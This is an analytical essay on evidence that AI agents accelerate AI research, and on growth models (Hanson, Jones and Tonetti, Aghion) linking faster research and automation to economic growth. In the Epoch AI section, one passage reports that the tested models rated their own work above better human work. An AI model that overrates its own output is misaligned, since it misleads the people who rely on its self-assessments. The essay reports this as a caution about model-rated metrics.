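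The number of lines of code is a poor measure of their value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic counts such fixes among the work that would not have happened without AI. The fixes therefore didn't save anyone four years of work, and their contribution to research depends on how much the errors had been slowing people down.

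Even so, for code output to rise eightfold, engineers must have changed what they do, using much more code for each hour of thinking, planning and discussion. If every project still needed the same mix of code and other work, the researcher in the example could produce at most 1.67 times as much code, because the other 24 hours of work would remain.

If output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of coding and other work, with an exponent of 0.4 on coding, then eight times as much code raises output per researcher by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Kwa similarly argues that, under standard economic assumptions, Anthropic's figure implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers from coding agents alone.

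| Code per engineer, relative to 2024 | Output per researcher | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 45 times | 4.6 times | 2.3 times |

The second row is less reliable than the first. The formula assumes that the value of extra code falls at the same rate however much code there is, but people can only read and use so much. Anthropic says that human code review is already a bottleneck. An automated reviewer may partly relieve it. One that the company tested on past changes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

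Code that passes automated tests may still be unusable. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Claude models, and people still supervised the work. An AI system that leads a project may spare its supervisor most of the effort or only a little, so the 26% can't be used as f, the machines' share of research effort in the growth models.

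OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Before June, the agents' total had been below that of the human staff. The figure measures effort rather than output, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless presented it as more than three days of research output for each day that humans work.

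The same OpenAI post gives reasons to count a day of an agent's work as less than a day of a researcher's. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Use also varied widely between researchers. At customer prices, the median researcher used just over $600 of computing a day on agents, while the top tenth used more than $7,000.

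In a second post in the series, published in November, OpenAI sorted its measurements into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs included lines of code, experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Of these, only the capability index measures progress in a research production function, where code and experiments count as research effort. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing had also grown, so it is unclear how much AI contributed.

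Success rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This rate doesn't measure how well agents would do on the rest of the work, and it could fall even as agents improve if people start giving them harder tasks.

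Tests with a fixed goal show the largest gains. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns that the result does not describe the speed of real training.

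In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

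Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions at which, in hindsight, the researcher had taken a detour. It showed AI models the work up to that point and had another copy of Claude judge their suggestions. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the human choice only about 20% of the time. AI advice could therefore prevent some wasted work, but a laboratory that always followed it would also override many good decisions.

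Epoch AI tested six models on its own research work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against the employee standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

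The weaknesses mostly concerned judgement. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a reason for caution about estimates, such as the 26%, that depend on a model's ratings.

These results are compatible with large gains in productivity. A draft that reaches 65% or 82% of the standard may save a researcher days, as long as the researcher can find its errors. If nobody checks the drafts, those errors can spread into later work. The test is stronger evidence against AI replacing researchers than against AI speeding them up.

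### Signs in the pace of AI progress

If AI is making research much faster, progress should eventually speed up too. The most striking evidence of this is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), hoping that companies would use pretraining loss for shared safety standards.

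*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines a record of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022, that OpenAI had tested on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Larger training runs and better data also lower the loss, so this is not a sevenfold increase in the growth of software efficiency. The LessWrong user gw thinks ordinary causes could explain most of the jump (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. It could then apply its accumulated ideas and unused computing power in quick succession.

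If that is right, the slow years and the fast months should be measured as one period. Over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier pace. It would also mean that the fast decline should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If the decline continues for another year or two, AI researchers become a more plausible cause.

Better data may have contributed as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods 3.7 times. More or better code in the training data could have a particularly large effect on OpenAI's measure, since the test consists of code. AI may still have contributed to these gains, because AI systems can help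 select and filter data.

The broader capability indexes show no such break in 2026. As with the Claude Sonnet models, one possible reason is reinforcement learning, which loss leaves out. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Researchers at METR have suggested another reason, though only as a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one piece of text at a time, while models differ in how well they use a long series of pieces to solve a problem.

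Capabilities did accelerate earlier, in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, and that the length of tasks AI can complete had grown about 40% faster since October 2024. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused either change. The more likely cause is reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

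Anthropic's models began improving faster later, towards the end of 2025, when coding agents were already useful. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the agents were responsible. In a later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, he notes that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up once each, by about twofold, at different times. If reasoning training explains the speedup at OpenAI, it could also explain the one at Anthropic. The two causes are hard to separate because better reasoning also produces better coding agents.

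The AI Futures Project, which built the model with separate variables for coding labour and research taste, puts more weight on AI's contribution. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive, probably in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The estimate is of the right quantity, the speed of progress, but the forecast also requires that the speedup keep growing and that AI overcome the weaknesses in judgement that Epoch AI found.

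Forecasters had considered a large acceleration unlikely. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and forecasters with strong records how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines training computation with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report median answers of 20% from the experts and 8% from the forecasters. OpenAI's record alone is not enough to answer that question, because a fall in loss does not translate directly into effective compute.

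### AI in chip design

In Hanson's model, faster software research does not directly change the price of computers over time. To change that price, AI must help design or manufacture better chips. The best-known evidence on whether it does is older than most of the figures on AI research and concerns small parts of the process.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained an AI system to arrange the large blocks on a chip. It produced layouts in less than six hours, which they reported were as good as or better than layouts that took human experts months. Google used the method for its own AI chips. But Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that older automatic methods often did better. Google's researchers objected that this comparison left out the system's training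 on earlier chips.

Even if the system works as well as Google says, it speeds up only one step. Suppose a chip generation takes 24 months, two of which go to arranging blocks. Doing that step instantly would make each generation arrive about 9% faster.

A more recent case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google chip by removing unnecessary bits. Google's engineers confirmed that the change was correct. Other design software independently found the same simplification later in the design process, so AlphaEvolve may have saved some work without improving the final chip.

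AlphaEvolve's effect on existing chips was easier to measure. It made an important part of the program that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. This took days of work, where engineers usually need months. In a growth model, the speedup counts as an improvement in software efficiency, S, because the chips stayed the same.

Hardware progress has not obviously accelerated so far. Computing per dollar has recently improved about 1.3-fold a year, no faster than the historical pace of Moore's law. AI could already be helping to offset the rising difficulty of improving hardware, which would otherwise have improved more slowly. The chip studies don't show whether this is happening, because they measure single steps and not the share of chip research that machines do. That share determines whether hardware progress passes the 20% threshold for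 self-sustaining acceleration.

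## From faster research to faster economic growth

Suppose AI researchers eventually make computer prices halve every six months, which would still allow for a six-month factory delay. A modeller can put this faster price decline into Hanson's formula for growth after machines replace workers.

| | Price halves every 24 months | Price halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 45% a year | 167% a year |
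| Output doubles every | 18 months | 5 months |
| Machine labour doubles every | 10 months | 2.7 months |
| Wages halve every | 24 months | 6 months |

A model that takes the path of prices as given can show how faster chip research would affect output only if the modeller already knows how that research will change prices.

The formula doesn't help find the right path, because nothing people do in the model changes it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If data centres run the AI systems that design chips, cancelling these projects slows the fall in computer prices. But in Hanson's equations, prices fall on a fixed schedule however many computers people buy.

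The model also gives nobody a reason to do research. If a tenth of all machine workers moved from production to chip design, output would immediately fall by about 2.6%, and computer prices would fall no faster than before. The best number of chip designers is therefore zero, and the model cannot help anyone decide how to divide computing between research and production.

### While prices are still speeding up

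Hanson's formula describes steady growth, in which the interest rate and the rate at which prices fall are both constant. Neither stays constant while AI is making prices fall faster and faster.

In one of his examples, investors have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. The interest rate is then their discount rate plus the growth rate of consumption. With a discount rate of 2%, the interest rate is 47% a year when output grows by 45%, and 169% when it grows by 167%. A $1,000 computer has to earn about $820 a year in the first case and $3,080 in the second to cover the interest and its loss of value.

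Investors therefore hold much less capital relative to output on the faster path. While they move to this lower ratio, output grows more slowly than the formula implies for the current rate of price decline. By the time growth is steady again, output is about 2.6 years behind where it would be if the formula had held throughout the change. A modeller who feeds in an accelerating path therefore has to solve the full equations, including people's saving decisions, rather than read a growth rate from the formula.

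### Weak links

Even a correct price path may be of little use for predicting output if other limits reduce the gains from cheap computing. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. One limit is that somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

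American growth has stayed near 2% a year through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises Jones's essay, suggests that it may have taken all of these inventions to keep growth at that rate.

Aghion and colleagues connect this pattern to Baumol's cost disease. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Farms now produce far more food per worker than they used to, but people don't eat far more, so they spend a smaller share of their income on food. Industries that are hard to improve take up a growing share of the economy and hold back overall growth.

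A production function for complementary tasks captures this:

Y = (w₁ × X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂ × X₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

X₁ is the output of the first task, w₁ is its weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Take a building firm in which design and construction have equal weight, with σ at 0.5. The function becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂).

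If both tasks start at 1 and AI produces ten times as many designs, output rises to 1.82. With a thousand times as many, it reaches 1.998. It can never exceed 2 while construction stays at 1.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the same function to ask what would happen if some tasks became unlimited and free. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

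(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Unlimited tasks | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of the economy | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited software would make the economy only 1% to 6% larger. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti assume that labour receives two thirds of GDP and that half of that share pays for tasks a remote worker could do. With their preferred σ of 0.3, performing all of those tasks without limit would raise output by less than a fifth.

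These are one-time gains. They exclude the extra capital a richer economy would accumulate, as well as faster research, which is the effect Yudkowsky cared about. They also depend heavily on σ, which is hard to measure for tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, but the elasticity between tasks may differ because firms can also change which tasks they give to machines.

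### Complementary jobs in Hanson's model

Hanson also calls jobs strong complements, meaning that doing one job better makes it more valuable to do the others well. But the version of his model with many kinds of jobs adds up the logarithms of their output, which makes the elasticity of substitution between them exactly 1. No job is then a weak link in Jones and Tonetti's sense, because enough output in some jobs can make up for a shortage in any other.

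Suppose computers do half of the jobs and their output in those jobs rises a thousandfold. Total output then rises 2.5-fold in Hanson's function, or 6.5-fold if the computers' output rises a millionfold. If the elasticity of substitution between jobs were 0.5 instead, total output would rise by about 21% in both cases.

The difference is just as large for growth rates. The table below keeps the border between human and machine jobs fixed and uses Hanson's other numbers.

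| Jobs done by people | Computer price halves every | Growth in Hanson's function | Eventual growth if the elasticity is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 24 months | 16% | 2.8% |
| Half | 6 months | 55% | 2.8% |
| None | 24 months | 45% | 45% |
| None | 6 months | 167% | 167% |

As long as people do half of the jobs, weak links make falling computer prices irrelevant to long-run growth, which depends only on population and general technology. That growth is 2.8%, lower than the 4.3% that Hanson starts from. Once machines do every job, the elasticity no longer affects steady growth, because output in every job rises at the same rate.

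### Growth paths with weak links

In a real economy, the division of tasks between people and machines keeps changing. Aghion and colleagues show that this can produce steady growth even with weak links. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which strengthens the weak links. With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year adds about 2% a year to labour productivity. Steady automation may therefore explain the long record of steady growth.

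Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, productivity growth in the private business sector up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. On this estimate, better machines raise productivity mainly because firms keep finding new tasks for them. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave a month earlier, puts automation's share of all past economic growth at about half.

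The measurement is rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If automation has advanced half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points a year.

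They then simulate two futures, one in which machines improve as they have in private business and one in which machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of machines over workers in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
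| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Eventual outcome in the main version | approaches 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

In the private business simulation, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. In the computer simulation, growth explodes, but slowly. In both simulations, the tasks that people still do hold growth back, even as the number of those tasks shrinks.

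The long run depends on whether machines can eventually do the last of those tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which workers improve. In the private business simulation, growth in this case looks the same as under full automation for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from early growth figures which outcome the economy was heading for.

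Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to weak links. But they also disagree about how soon automation will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper it discusses. The forecast is higher because it assumes earlier automation.

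The simulations also leave out the situation that concerned Yudkowsky, in which AI researchers become very productive while people still do most other jobs. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses a fixed share of ordinary output, so machines take over research and production at the same pace. Faster thinking could increase research only by first increasing GDP. Their results are therefore more informative about how automation spreads through an economy than about an acceleration that begins inside AI companies.

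### How fast automation must advance

In Davidson and colleagues' model, weak links don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Aghion and colleagues' production function can be used to estimate how fast that is.

Let h be the share of tasks that people still do, and L the number of workers. However much machine labour there is, output cannot exceed a limit proportional to

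L × h^(−1/(1−σ)).

With σ at 0.5, this is L/h², so halving the human share of tasks quadruples the limit. There are half as many weak links, and twice as many people work on each one.

The limit has to rise at least as fast as machine labour for people's tasks not to hold output back at all. This means the human share of tasks must fall by 29% each time machine labour doubles if σ is 0.5, and by 38% if σ is 0.3. The table applies this requirement to the growth of machine labour in Hanson's economy.

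| Computer price halves every | Machine labour doubles every | Human share must halve every, σ = 0.5 | Human share must halve every, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 10 months | 21 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 2.7 months | 5.4 months | 3.9 months |

These are demanding rates. In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the human share initially takes about 17 years to halve.

Explosive growth requires much less than this, because output can accelerate even while people's tasks hold it back. If each doubling of machine labour cuts the human share by a small, constant percentage, the limit on output rises with each doubling. Davidson and colleagues' threshold, when AI contributes to every sector, is machines doing 13% of the work in the Cobb-Douglas version. With σ at 0.5, a cut of 4.5% per doubling makes output respond to machine labour as it would at that threshold. With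 σ at 0.3, the cut has to be 6.3%.

This condition is easier to meet but harder to keep meeting, because AI systems have to become more capable as well as more numerous, as in Tadepalli's model of research. If their progress stops at the last 5% of tasks, the acceleration stops too.

Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation explodes for the same basic reason, so the two papers differ more on how long it takes to overcome weak links than on whether it can be done. In that simulation, 1% more research effort eventually makes machines about 3.3% better, not far below the 5% figure for chips. But machines begin by taking over only 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. Tadepalli's estimates for AI research imply about 92% a year if the recent growth in task length continues. That figure describes what AI could do in one kind of work, done almost entirely on computers. In the economy as a whole,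 the rate also depends on robots, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise, so it is probably much lower than 92%, though it could easily be higher than 4%.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI systems may become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities are necessary for software progress to speed up further software progress.

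They think a narrow acceleration is the more likely of the two in the near term. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct. AI could therefore solve old problems in mathematics while progress remained slow in fields where answers are harder to check.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on the pass-through, the percentage by which they improve when software efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose that software efficiency follows dS/dt = S^p, and that the pass-through changes by r% for each 1% rise in S. Software progress accelerates if p is above 1. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

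p + r > 1.

If p = 1.2 and r = −0.5, each improvement in software does less for the rest of the economy than the one before. Once software efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are growing only an eighth as fast. If the pass-through starts at 1, broad capabilities improve by at most a factor of about 7.4, even as software efficiency goes to infinity, so in this model an intelligence explosion would barely affect the rest of the economy.

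Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data is one reason the pass-through might fall. An AI company can produce unlimited practice problems in programming, but it has to collect examples of good nursing or negotiation from the outside world. They also describe how a narrow acceleration could spread. A system good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nursing as well.

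Software can also have weak links. If two processes each take half of the computation for training a model, and AI researchers can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. The result would be a growth spurt, which Cunningham and colleagues consider likely because AI helps much more with some parts of model development than with others.

So far, AI has had little measurable effect on the broader economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three. The survey mostly covers a period before coding agents were useful, and executives may be poor forecasters of AI. GDP also misses some benefits, since people value chatbots at much more than the companies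 earn from them. Still, the effects reported in the survey are much smaller than the gains reported inside AI companies, as one would expect if narrow capabilities were ahead of broad ones.

### From output back to research

Higher output can also speed up research, because a richer economy can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model. Better AI raises output, some of the output pays for more computing and data, and the added computing and data produce better AI. This loop can accelerate AI progress even if algorithms never improve.

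Output here can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue, and the strength of the loop is very different in the two cases.

With these loops included, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes a sum of three parts:

- **Software:** better AI improves algorithms, which make AI better.
- **Training:** better AI earns money for more training computation and data.
- **Research computing:** better AI earns money for more experiments and more AI researchers.

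If the parts add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without outside help. The software part came to 0.56 in the earlier calculation, so the other two must total more than 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues don't calculate those two parts, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. It leaves out the benefit of extra data and assumes that computing accounts for two thirds of research spending, in line with one estimate they cite. The sum then passes 1 if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the money available for computing by about 4%.

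AI companies seem to exceed this. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, while Anthropic's models gained 16 points in about a year and a half, so revenue grew about 10% per point. The economy as a whole falls far short. If AI keeps improving at that pace and raises output by the 0.8% that executives expect over three years, each point adds less than 0.03% to output.

The figure for companies probably overstates the strength of the loop. Some of the revenue growth came from customers who were late to adopt existing models, and that growth would have happened without better ones. Cunningham and colleagues also note that investors, rather than customers, fund most of the companies' spending, so the computing budget depends on what investors expect. If all the companies buy more chips at once, they bid up the price, and their money buys less computing than the calculation assumes.

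AI companies' budgets also cannot keep growing much faster than the economy. Spending that triples each year would rise from 1% of GDP to all of it in just over four years if GDP hardly grew. Well before then, AI investment could keep growing at that pace only if AI were also raising output in the rest of the economy, where the tasks people still do may limit output.
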